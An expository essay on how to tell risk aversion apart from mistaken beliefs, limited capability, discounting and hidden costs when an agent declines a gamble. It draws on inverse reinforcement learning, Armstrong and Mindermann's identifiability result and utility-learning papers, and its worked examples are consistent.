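# Telling risk aversion apart from mistaken beliefs, limited capability and discounting

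## One refused gamble and its five possible explanations

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected amount. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from choices such as which insurance people buy, which lotteries they take in a laboratory, and whether they start a business. Researchers who study artificial agents infer it from the tasks an agent accepts or declines. But people and artificial agents may also turn down a favourable gamble because they have the odds wrong, have calculated badly, don't want to wait for the money, or face a drawback that the observer didn't record.

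### The offer and the benchmark

An agent declines a gamble in which it would pay $1 now and receive $2 later if a task succeeds, or nothing if the task fails. The true chance of success is 0.6, so the gamble would return 0.6 × $2 = $1.20 on average, an expected gain of $0.20.

Offers of this shape are common. Andersen, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2014), in *Risk and Time Preferences of Entrepreneurs*, similarly describe founding a small business as a risky step with early costs and late gains. They argue that predicting who will take it requires knowing people's attitude to risk, their patience and their beliefs about the likelihood of profit. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models (AI systems that generate text and code) programming contracts that paid $1 for correct work and charged $1 for incorrect work.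 The refused gamble has the same net payoffs.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. The observer compares the agent with a *benchmark policy*, which is optimal under an assumed objective, environment, horizon and set of options. Here the observer assumes that the agent wants as much money as possible on average, knows the odds, calculates without error, does not mind waiting, and gives up nothing beyond the dollar at stake. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain is 2p − 1 dollars, so the benchmark policy is to accept whenever p is above 0.5. A refusal at 0.6 is a *deviation*, a difference between what the agent does and what the benchmark policy prescribes.

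The observer made five assumptions, and if any one of them is false, that can explain the refusal. Each calculation below relaxes one assumption and keeps the other four.

### Risk aversion

Expected-utility theory models an agent as if it maximised the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. If the function is a straight line in money, only the average payoff matters. If it is concave, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Losing a dollar then takes away more utility than winning a dollar adds, so the agent is risk-averse.

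Such an agent has a *decision threshold*, the lowest probability of success at which it accepts. At the threshold p* it is indifferent between the gamble and its present wealth w, which gives the equation that Barkan and colleagues use for their contracts:

p* u(w + 1) + (1 − p*) u(w − 1) = u(w)

Putting a number on this requires a measure of curvature. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, supplied the standard one, which Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, write as −u″(w)/u′(w), or minus the second derivative of utility divided by the first. This is the *coefficient of absolute risk aversion*, α. It is the same at every level of wealth if u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw). Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, explain that researchers like this family of functions because prior wealth, which they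 often cannot observe, does not affect the choice. The drawback, they add, is that economists generally expect people to become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer.

With this function and w = 0, the indifference equation becomes p*(1 − exp(−α)) + (1 − p*)(1 − exp(α)) = 0, and solving for p* gives

p* = exp(α) / (1 + exp(α))

The threshold approaches the benchmark value of 0.5 as α approaches zero, and rises towards 1 as α grows. The agent refuses the gamble at 0.6 if exp(α) exceeds 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which means α is above ln 1.5, or about 0.41 per dollar.

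The *certainty equivalent* expresses the same attitude in money. It is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. At α = 0.2 it is about $0.10, which is only half the gamble's expected gain but still positive, so the agent accepts. At α = 0.5 it is about −$0.05, so the agent would pay about five cents to avoid the gamble.

An agent with an α of 0.41 per dollar is very risk-averse. Under the exponential function, no prize, however large, adds more than 1 to utility, while a loss of $2 subtracts exp(2α) − 1, which is 1.25 when α = ln 1.5. The agent would therefore turn down a coin toss that loses $2 on tails and wins a million on heads. Barseghyan and colleagues restate a general result by the economist Matthew Rabin: someone who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.10 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any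 sum at all. People seem to avoid small risks but still take moderate ones, so Rabin concluded that expected-utility theory explains such behaviour badly. One possible reply is that each choice is part of a lifelong problem, and the same utility function need not apply to every choice in it.

An agent can also dislike risk without any curvature in its utility function. An agent with *loss aversion* weighs a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and it declines this gamble if the ratio of those weights is above 1.5. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated the ratio at 2.25 in their experiments, which would be more than enough for the agent to decline.

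### Mistaken belief

An agent bases its decision on its *beliefs*, the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, including its own success. These may differ from the true probabilities. Suppose that the agent cares only about the average payoff but puts the chance of success at q. It expects to gain 2q − 1 dollars and declines if q is below 0.5, so underestimating the chance of success by a little over ten percentage points is enough to make it refuse.

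A smaller misjudgement combined with some risk aversion can also produce the refusal. By the threshold formula, an agent with belief q declines whenever α exceeds ln(q/(1 − q)). At q = 0.55 the required α is 0.20, half of what an accurate agent would need. An overconfident agent, by contrast, can be very risk-averse and still appear willing to take risks. If it puts its chance of success at 0.8, it accepts the gamble unless α is above 1.39.

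### Limited capability

An agent may want the right thing, believe the right thing and still choose badly. A *capability limit* is a failure to work out or carry out the best action for one's own preferences and beliefs. The simplest way to model it is *choice noise*, random variation that neither preferences nor beliefs explain. Under the widely used logit rule, the better option is more likely, and the more so the larger its advantage. Here acceptance is worth $0.20 more than refusal, and the agent declines with probability

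1 / (1 + exp(0.2λ))

where λ measures how sensitive its choices are to value, per dollar. At λ = 0 the agent tosses a coin. At λ = 1 it declines 45 per cent of the time and at λ = 10 about 12 per cent. A single refusal is thus close to worthless as evidence of risk aversion if λ might be low. Economists allow for this when they estimate preferences: Andersen and colleagues compute the expected utility of each lottery and then use a linking function to turn the two values into the likelihood of the observed choice.

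The logit rule never makes the worse option more likely than the better one. At λ = 1, an agent following the rule would refuse ten times in a row in about one of every 3,000 runs of ten. But limited capability can also cause systematic errors. An agent might subtract the $1 price from the $2 prize, multiply the remaining $1 by 0.6, and compare the resulting $0.60 with the price. Because this method counts the price twice, the agent will decline every time.

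### Discounting

The agent pays the dollar now and, if it wins, receives the two dollars later. The *discount factor* δ is the weight an agent gives to a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. If the delay is one period, the gamble is worth 1.2δ − 1 dollars to an agent that is otherwise like the benchmark, and the agent refuses it when δ is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Whether that much impatience is plausible depends on the length of the period. A δ of 0.83 corresponds to a discount rate of 20 per cent per period. Andersen and colleagues report that experiments of their kind typically find annual rates between 7 and 11 per cent, once the analysis allows for concave utility. A person with such a rate would refuse only if the $2 were roughly 1.7 to 2.7 years away. If the delay were a week, discounting could explain the refusal only if the agent valued a dollar next year at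 less than a hundredth of a cent today.

### A wrong benchmark

The observer may have described the problem incorrectly, so that refusing is the agent's best choice. An unrecorded cost above $0.20, such as a fee, the effort the task takes or a better use for the dollar, would make the gamble unfavourable. The observer may also be wrong about the figure of 0.6.

People offered a later payment have to remember to collect it and may doubt that it will come. An observer who overlooks these drawbacks will mistake their effect for impatience. Andersen and colleagues therefore delayed the earlier payment by a month for half of their subjects, so that both options lay in the future and carried the same inconvenience and doubt.

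Omissions can also make an agent look less risk-averse than it is. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, study fallbacks that a decision-maker can use after seeing how a gamble turned out, such as bankruptcy protection. They prove that access to a fallback always makes choices less risk-averse. In the running example, an agent with α = 1 has a threshold of 0.73 and refuses at 0.6. If a guarantee caps its loss at $0.25, it accepts. An observer who did not know of the guarantee would conclude that α was below 0.41.

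### What the refusal can identify

*Identification* means that an unlimited amount of data of a given kind would rule out all but one explanation or parameter value. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual statistical definition, which is roughly that different values of the parameter always produce different distributions of data. Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when they predict exactly the same behaviour in the data at hand, and more data of that kind will not distinguish them.

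The refused gamble does not identify the cause of the refusal. An agent with α = 0.5, one that believes its chance is 0.45, one with δ = 0.8 and one with a hidden cost of $0.25 all decline. Each would also decline every time if the offer were repeated a thousand times. Repeated refusals are evidence against only random error, because an agent with λ = 1 would accept more than half the time. Even if an observer knew that risk aversion was the cause, the refusal would give only a lower bound on α.

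Varying the odds makes the estimate under each explanation more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose the observer offers the gamble at many different chances of success and finds that the agent switches from refusing to accepting at exactly 0.7. If risk aversion is responsible, α is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If impatience is responsible, δ is 1/1.4, or 0.71. If a hidden cost is responsible, it is $0.40. If a mistaken belief is responsible, the agent puts its chance at 0.5 when the truth is 0.7. The choices fit all of these explanations equally well.

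Explanations that are observationally equivalent on one set of data may be distinguishable with other data. Barseghyan and colleagues show this for insurance. The amount a household will pay for one policy is consistent with a whole curve of combinations of risk aversion and believed risk. The amount it will pay for a second policy with a different deductible (the part of a loss the household bears itself) is consistent with another curve. For the usual one-parameter utility functions, the two curves cross at a single point, so only one combination fits both amounts. Some formal results about how far any record of behaviour can, in principle, separate such explanations are discouraging.

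### Why the cause matters

Two explanations can fit the same past choices and still predict different future ones. Barseghyan and colleagues imagine households that face a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.05, and an observer who knows what each will pay for full insurance. A regulator then proposes a deductible of 2,500. By their equations, a household that would pay 1,500 for full cover will pay about 1,340 for the reduced cover if it knows the true risk and is simply risk-averse. If it treats the loss as twice as likely as it is, less of its caution comes from risk aversion, and it will pay only about 1,220. An observer who picks the wrong model will therefore mispredict demand for the new policy, even though the model fits demand for the old one perfectly.

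The same is true of the refused gamble. Suppose the next offer is ten times as large, $10 for a possible $20, with the same odds and delay.

| Explanation of the refusal at $1 | Response to the $10 offer | What would bring the agent to accept at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, α = 0.5 | Declines, and would do so at any chance below 0.99 | Smaller stakes, or insurance against the loss |
| Mistaken belief, q = 0.45 | Declines | Evidence of its real success rate |
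| Choice noise, λ = 1 | Declines 12% of the time, down from 45% | Help with the calculation |
| Discounting, δ = 0.8 | Declines | Earlier payment |
| Fixed hidden cost of $0.25 | Accepts | Removal of the cost; the observer's model needs the correction |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour, since a remedy for the wrong cause may have no effect. For example, prompt payment won't make a pessimist with q = 0.45 more willing to gamble, and an agent with α = 0.5 will still refuse after learning the accurate odds.

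The cause of the refusal also determines whether there is a mistake to correct. An agent that declines because it dislikes risk is acting on its own preferences, and pushing it into the gamble makes it worse off by its own standards, but one that declines because it has the odds wrong is missing something it would want. Barseghyan and colleagues observe that once caution is traced to misperceived risk, the welfare debate is about whether to judge people's interests by their incorrect beliefs or by the objective probabilities.

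Andersen and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint that too many people start businesses. Judging whether there are too many requires a benchmark and an understanding of why people entered. Their experiments included people at a Copenhagen trade fair for entrepreneurs and samples of other Danes. Under expected-utility theory, owners of small firms were neither more nor less risk-averse than the general population, but they were more optimistic about the best outcome of a lottery and more willing to wait for a certain reward. Because the lotteries had stated odds, this optimism is not direct evidence of what the owners believed about their own firms. The results do count against the assumption that people who take business risks must like risk.

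## What an observed policy reveals about risk preference

The refused gamble is one choice in one situation. An observer might learn more from the agent's complete policy, but how much more depends mostly on what the observer assumes about how well the agent chooses.

### Inferring an objective from a policy

Computer scientists usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state. The refused gamble is a small MDP. The agent begins with a dollar and an offer. If it declines, it keeps the dollar. If it accepts, it has a 0.6 probability of moving to a state with two dollars and a 0.4 probability of moving to a state with nothing.

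Solving an MDP means finding the best policy for given rewards. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, and tries to infer the rewards that the agent is pursuing.

Several reward functions will fit even if the agent chooses perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that a single expert's policy identifies the reward only up to a function of the state, however much data the observer has. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the whole family. If r is one reward function that fits, δ is the discount factor and h is any function of the state, then

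r(s, a) + δ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

fits equally well, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The added terms pay the agent a bonus for arriving in a state and take the bonus back when it leaves, so they never change which action is best. Without further restrictions, the observer also can't recover the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs together.

Observing an optimal agent in many different environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a different ambiguity that arises when the agent may be irrational. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

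### Splitting a policy into a planner and an objective

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything about the agent's rationality, such as false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with an observed policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

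Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and returns that policy. This planner fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with any reward function. Since the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, further observation of the agent cannot help identify the reward function.

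An agent accepts the dollar gamble when the chance of success is at least 0.7 and declines it otherwise. Each pair below produces this policy.

| Planner | Objective |
|---|---|
| Chooses optimally | Exponential utility of money, with α = 0.85 |
| Chooses optimally, but takes each chance of success to be 0.2 lower than it is | Average money |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for accepting at 0.7 or above and for declining below 0.7; otherwise nothing |
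| Follows the 0.7 rule whatever the objective | Every outcome is worth zero |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for accepting at 0.7 or above and for declining below 0.7; otherwise nothing |

An economist would take the explanations in the first two rows seriously. The last three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs, which anyone can construct mechanically from any policy. In the third and fourth rows the agent never makes a mistake, because its behaviour is the best possible for its objective, but in the fifth row it makes the worst available choice every time.

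The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the gap between the best achievable value and the value a policy achieves. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, every policy the observer could follow for the agent has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function.

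### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

The usual objection to a result like this is that the degenerate pairs are contrived and an observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this objection using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

Their argument has two steps. First, applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Second, programs for the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy. The program for the third row of the table, for example, writes out the policy, awards a point for following it, and adds a short loop that picks the action with the most points. So the degenerate pairs are always within a small constant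 of the length of the shortest compatible pair.

This depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair has a very long one. The proof therefore assumes that operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary languages.

A second result applies to any plausible, non-degenerate pair of planner and reward function. If we reverse the sign of the reward and replace the planner with one that treats each reward function as the original treated its negative, the two reversals cancel and the policy is unchanged. The new pair's description is hardly any longer, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants money and pursues it fairly well from one that wants to lose money and is correspondingly bad at losing it.

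Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a sensible person would choose is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that preferring simpler pairs would lead to the wrong answer. Their main evidence is that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has yet found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible pair is among the simplest, it would only tie with the degenerate pairs, so a simplicity rule still could not single it out.

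The theorem is so strong because it allows every planner, including ones that no biologist or engineer would expect to find. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. They do not conclude that inference is hopeless, and suggest building a minimal set of such assumptions into it.

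### Restricting the planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already demonstrated inference under assumptions of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They restrict the agent's planner to a small family. The agent may have false beliefs about the world, which it updates correctly on new evidence. It may also discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). This is called *hyperbolic discounting*, and it leads the agent to make plans and later abandon them. The agent also chooses with the logit noise from the refused-gamble example. The observer starts with a probability distribution over utilities, beliefs, k and the amount of noise, and updates it jointly by Bayes' rule after watching the agent move around a simple map.

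In one example, an agent takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and eats there instead. This makes little sense as an efficient plan, since the agent never reaches the café and could have gone to a closer doughnut shop. It does make sense if the agent discounts hyperbolically and does not foresee its own change of mind, because such an agent can prefer the café from a distance and then prefer the doughnuts once they are nearby. The observer can then infer that the agent values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when it passes the shop.

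Evans and colleagues then gave the model three episodes, in which the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent judged that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points.

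That margin includes an even split, so the agreement between people and model is loose. The comparison also uses human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Armstrong and Mindermann locate the unobservable assumptions in that judgement. The experiment supports the claim that a restricted family of planners yields explanations people find natural. It can't show that those explanations are true, because the agent on the map had only the preferences its designers built into its path.

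Some ambiguity remained despite the restriction. In another episode, the agent took a long route to the café, passing a noodle shop that was closed. It might have been avoiding the doughnuts, or it might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If the observer thinks the agent believed the shop was open, the route is evidence that it strongly likes noodles, but if the agent knew the shop was closed, the route is no evidence about noodles either way. The conclusion about preference depends on the conclusion about belief, as it did for the households buying insurance.

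### The utilities that fit an optimal agent

Risk attitude is not among the quantities in that model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, make it the only unknown. They consider an agent, called the expert, that acts for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The expert follows a policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

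where U is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. The rewards describe the task, and U describes the expert's attitude to risk in performing it. A concave U makes the expert risk-averse, a convex U makes it risk-seeking, and a straight line brings back ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Lazzati and Metelli make the strong assumptions that the observer knows the rewards and that the expert knows the transition probabilities and chooses optimally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a known reward function can help an observer identify an agent's beliefs. Lazzati and Metelli instead assume the beliefs are correct and use the known rewards to learn about utility.

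Because U applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the expert has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli consider a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble more readily if they have already won €1,000 than if they have won nothing. An expert with a linear utility function, or with the exponential one used for the refused gamble, would ignore past winnings. Ten of the fifteen laboratory members who described their plans for a five-step problem let winnings affect their choices. This counts against both functions, although carelessness could have produced some of the variation.

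Rewriting the refused gamble in this form shows how much a choice reveals. Let the total be 1 if the agent keeps its dollar, 2 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so that H = 2 and U(2) = 2. Declining at a chance of 0.6 is optimal if

U(1) ≥ 0.6 × U(2) + 0.4 × U(0) = 1.2

Every increasing utility function with U(1) between 1.2 and 2 therefore fits. Lazzati and Metelli call such a collection the *feasible set*. It contains the exponential function with α = 0.5, for which U(1) is about 1.24, and countless others, which can take any increasing shape between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2.

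In their own first example, the expert can choose between two actions. The first leads to a total of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5, and 1 with probability 0.4. The second leads to 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The expert chooses the first, which is optimal if

0.1 U(2) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.4 U(1) ≥ 0.8 U(1.5) + 0.2 U(1)

With U(2) = 2 this simplifies to U(1.5) ≤ ⅔(1 + U(1)). A linear utility function fails this test, since 1.5 is more than 1.33. This is expected, because the first action yields 1.35 on average and the second yields 1.40. No concave function passes either. Concavity requires U(1.5) to be at least halfway between U(1) and 2, and both conditions can hold only if U(1) is at least 2. But U(1) must be less than 2 if U is increasing and U(2) = 2. So if the expert is optimal, this choice shows that it is not risk-averse over the whole range.

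The observed policy shows little else. The feasible set includes both a function with U(1) = 0.125 and U(1.5) = 0.63 and one with U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6. A fair coin toss between 2 and nothing has a utility of 1 under both functions. Given a choice between this toss and 1 for certain, an agent with the first function takes the toss, and an agent with the second prefers the sure amount.

In some environments, an agent's behavior reveals nothing about its risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when every action has a certain result, an expert with any utility function in their class has the same optimal policies as a risk-neutral one. This is because each plan leads to a single known total, and an increasing utility function ranks plans in the same order as their totals. An agent with α = 0.5 and an avid gambler would both exchange $1 for a guaranteed $2. So if an agent turns down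 the larger of two totals it knows are certain, the curvature of its utility function can't be the reason.

### Predicting choices in another environment

An observer often wants to know an agent's risk attitude to predict how it will behave in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli show that two utility functions can both explain an expert's policy in one environment but prescribe different actions in another.

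Their first case changes the probabilities. The expert prefers a first action, which gives a total of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, to a second, which gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. This choice is optimal whenever U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Two utility functions that satisfy this condition both have U(0.25) = 0.01 and U(1) = 1.99, but U(0.75) is 0.02 in the first and 0.99 in the second. The second action is then changed to yield 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which makes it worth 0.597 under either function. The first action is worth 0.505 under the first function and 0.7475 under the second, so only the agent with the first function switches.

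The two functions in that case are very different, but similar functions can also lead to different choices. In a second case, Lazzati and Metelli keep the probabilities and change the rewards. The two functions differ only at a total of 1, where the first assigns 0.9 and the second 0.8, and they agree on the totals of 0.5 and 1.5. Both explain the original behaviour. With the new rewards, one action is worth 0.80 to both agents, and the alternative is worth 0.81 to the first agent and 0.72 to the second.

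Observing the expert in several environments narrows the feasible set to the utility functions that fit its choices in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the set shrinks to a single function if the observer has every deterministic optimal policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. An observer who can vary the choices can recover the function by offering the agent either a sure total x or a gamble that pays H with probability p and otherwise nothing, then raising p until the agent switches to the gamble. At that point U(x) = pH, so repeating this for every x traces out the whole function.

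This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that more environments need not help, because the two results differ only in their assumptions about the planner. If the planner is known to be optimal and to know the odds, only U is unknown, and each new environment constrains it further. If the planner is also unknown, each new environment constrains only the combination of planner and U, so the agent that switches at 0.7 in the dollar gamble may still be either risk-averse or pessimistic.

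### When the agent is not optimal

The agent that counted the price of the dollar gamble twice cared only about average money, but it would decline the gamble even with a 0.95 chance of winning. An observer who assumes the agent acts optimally will conclude that U(1) is at least 1.9, which means an α above 2.9 per dollar under the exponential function. The agent's true utility function is a straight line, with U(1) = 1.

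More offers of this kind would not expose the error, because the agent makes the same mistake each time and its choices remain consistent with one another and with extreme risk aversion. Random mistakes are easier to detect. If an agent declines at 0.9 and later accepts at 0.7, the first choice requires U(1) to be at least 1.8 and the second requires it to be at most 1.4. No utility function satisfies both, so the feasible set is empty and the observer knows that some assumption is false.

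An observer could allow for small errors by also keeping utility functions for which the behaviour is almost optimal. Lazzati and Metelli define a suitable measure of the shortfall, the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the observed policy. They accept functions for which the total shortfall is below a chosen tolerance. They introduce the tolerance because real data are finite and estimates are imprecise, but it could also allow for carelessness by the agent.

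The size of an error is hard to judge because it depends on the utility function, which the observer is trying to learn. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can be compatible with the same expert even though some policies are arbitrarily close to optimal for the first and at least 1 short of optimal for the second. For example, suppose totals run from 0 to 3, with U(0) = 0 and U(3) = 3, and the expert prefers an even chance of 3 or nothing to a sure total of 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 1.5, so any function with U(1) below 1.5 fits. Let one compatible function have U(1) = 1.49 and the other U(1) = 0.3. Choosing the sure total instead would lower expected utility by 0.01 under the first function and by 1.2 under the second.

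Lazzati and Metelli raise this as a problem for imitation, because a system that learned the wrong compatible function could perform almost perfectly by that function and badly by the expert's. It is equally a problem for diagnosis, because an observer who sees an agent take the sure total can't tell whether the agent erred slightly or badly without already knowing how much it dislikes risk.

Assuming that the agent improves is less demanding than assuming that it is optimal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching an agent that chooses badly at first but learns. They consider agents whose average regret vanishes over time, and agents whose choices converge to the optimal policy with logit noise. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward in these settings, and prove that no guarantee is possible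 in other cases. The observer still needs to know something about how the agent's errors behave.

### Choosing the environments interactively

An observer who can design the environments can prompt informative choices rather than wait for them. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) study such an observer, intended for automated financial advice. In each round, the observer sets the probabilities of various losses under each available action, the agent picks its best action, and the observer uses that choice to design the next round.

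They describe risk attitude by the weight an agent gives to bad outcomes, whereas Lazzati and Metelli used a utility function. One component of their description is the average of the worst share κ of outcomes, known in finance as *average value at risk*. Suppose one candidate agent minimises its average loss and another minimises the average of its worst half of outcomes. Both must choose between a sure loss of 0.5 and a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has an average loss of 0.4, so the first agent takes it. In the worst half of outcomes its average loss is 0.8, so the second agent prefers the sure loss, and this single choice distinguishes the two agents.

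Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different candidates that satisfy their technical conditions. The result requires at least three possible losses. With only two, every candidate would choose the action with the smaller chance of the larger loss, so their answers would never differ. A second theorem covers endless sequences of decisions in which the agent also discounts the future, so the right environments can separate candidates that differ only in patience.

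To combine the answers, the observer penalizes each candidate whenever the agent's choice would be suboptimal under that candidate. The penalty is the choice's extra risk over the optimal choice, as measured by that candidate, and a candidate's weight falls exponentially with its total penalty. The true candidate never receives a penalty, because the agent always acts optimally. Cheng and colleagues prove that its weight approaches 1 even if the observer picks the environments at random.

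However, random questions were slow, needing up to 5,000 rounds in simulations with 36 candidates and single-period choices. Questions designed to separate the leading candidates worked much faster. A financial adviser's client would not answer hundreds of questions, but the observer can reach a confident answer sooner by making the weights react more strongly to each penalty, though this risks settling on the wrong candidate. Cheng and colleagues show that if the losses themselves are the costs, a single question with L options can in principle separate L candidates. But they designed questions with only two options, partly because an agent with many options may fail to pick the best one.

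The method requires the observer to control the probabilities, which is realistic for a questionnaire but much less so for driving, where the car's physics limits what the observer can change. It also requires the agent to act optimally on those probabilities. Cheng and colleagues outline a version in which riskier actions merely become less likely, but leave open whether it would identify the true candidate.

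The remaining requirement is that the observer's list include the true risk attitude. Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when it does not, using 21 candidate values of κ and an agent whose true value, 0.24, lay midway between two of them. With designed questions, the weights eventually settled on the nearest available value, but random questions left the value unresolved. Settling on a nearby value is harmless if the agent has a risk attitude of the assumed kind. But the list contains only risk attitudes and discount factors, so no entry describes an agent that misjudges the stated odds, and the observer may become confident in whichever risk attitude best reproduces the resulting choices.

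## Risk aversion and mistaken beliefs

An agent that misjudges the odds can look risk-averse because expected-utility theory multiplies probabilities by utilities, and choices reveal only the products. An agent offered the dollar gamble compares the utility of gaining a dollar, multiplied by its believed chance of success, with the utility of losing one, multiplied by its believed chance of failure. An agent with α = 0.5 loses 1.65 times as much utility from losing a dollar as it gains from winning one. This ratio exceeds the true odds of 1.5 to 1, so the agent declines. A pessimist who values every dollar equally also declines, because it thinks the odds are worse than even.

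### When a dollar is worth more in one state than another

Two agents with different beliefs can also make the same bets if a dollar's value to one of them depends on the outcome. Suppose an agent knows that a task has a 0.6 chance of success, but a dollar is worth 1.83 times as much to it if the task fails, perhaps because failure would leave it short of money. It gives success a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and failure a weight of 0.4 × 1.83 ≈ 0.73. The ratio of these weights is about 0.45 to 0.55, so the agent makes the same bets on the task as one that values dollars equally in both cases and puts the chance of success at 0.45.

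Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. If the utility in any state is multiplied by a positive number and the state's probability is divided by the same number, their product stays the same. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then gives a different belief and a different utility function that fit the same choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both a probability and a utility function from an agent's preferences. His axioms require, among other things, that the agent rank prizes in the same order in every state, and that the event it prefers to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. The two agents above have the same preferences, so either both satisfy the axioms or neither does. Savage gets a unique probability only by also assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state, which no choice between bets can confirm.

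The assumption is doubtful in health insurance, because illness affects people's quality of life as well as their bills. Barseghyan and colleagues give this as one reason why economists rarely use health plans to estimate risk aversion. They also describe a study by Charles Cicchetti and Jeffrey Dubin of about 10,000 telephone customers in Colorado, who could pay $0.45 a month to insure wiring with an expected repair cost of about $0.275. Cicchetti and Dubin allowed for a direct taste for being insured, such as a belief that insured customers got faster service, and found that it explained many of the purchases. The average household's estimated risk aversion added almost nothing to what it would pay. But prices and risks hardly varied in the data, so the split between taste and risk aversion is uncertain.

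### Exponential utility as pessimism

For exponential utility, the trade-off between curvature and belief has an exact form. The certainty equivalent c of a gamble X satisfies exp(−αc) = E[exp(−αX)], so

c = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)]

where the expectation uses the true probabilities p. The other side of the equivalence needs a measure of how far an alternative belief q is from p. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

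KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The result is that

−(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)] = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/α) KL(q‖p) }

To prove it, write M for E[exp(−αX)] and define a tilted belief q*(x) = p(x) exp(−αx)/M, which moves probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Taking logarithms gives log(q*(x)/p(x)) = −αx − log M. Substituting this into the expression in braces cancels the E_q[X] term and leaves

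(1/α) KL(q‖q*) − (1/α) log M

Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at q = q*. The remaining term is the certainty equivalent.

An agent with accurate beliefs and exponential utility therefore values each gamble exactly as if it cared only about the average monetary payoff but an opponent chose the odds. The opponent incurs a penalty for choosing odds that differ from the true ones, and a larger α makes this penalty smaller.

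For the dollar gamble with α = 0.5, M is 0.6 × exp(−0.5) + 0.4 × exp(0.5), or about 1.023. The tilted chance of success is 0.6 × exp(−0.5)/1.023, or about 0.36. At those odds the gamble loses $0.289 on average. Adding back the penalty of $0.243 gives the certainty equivalent of about −$0.046.

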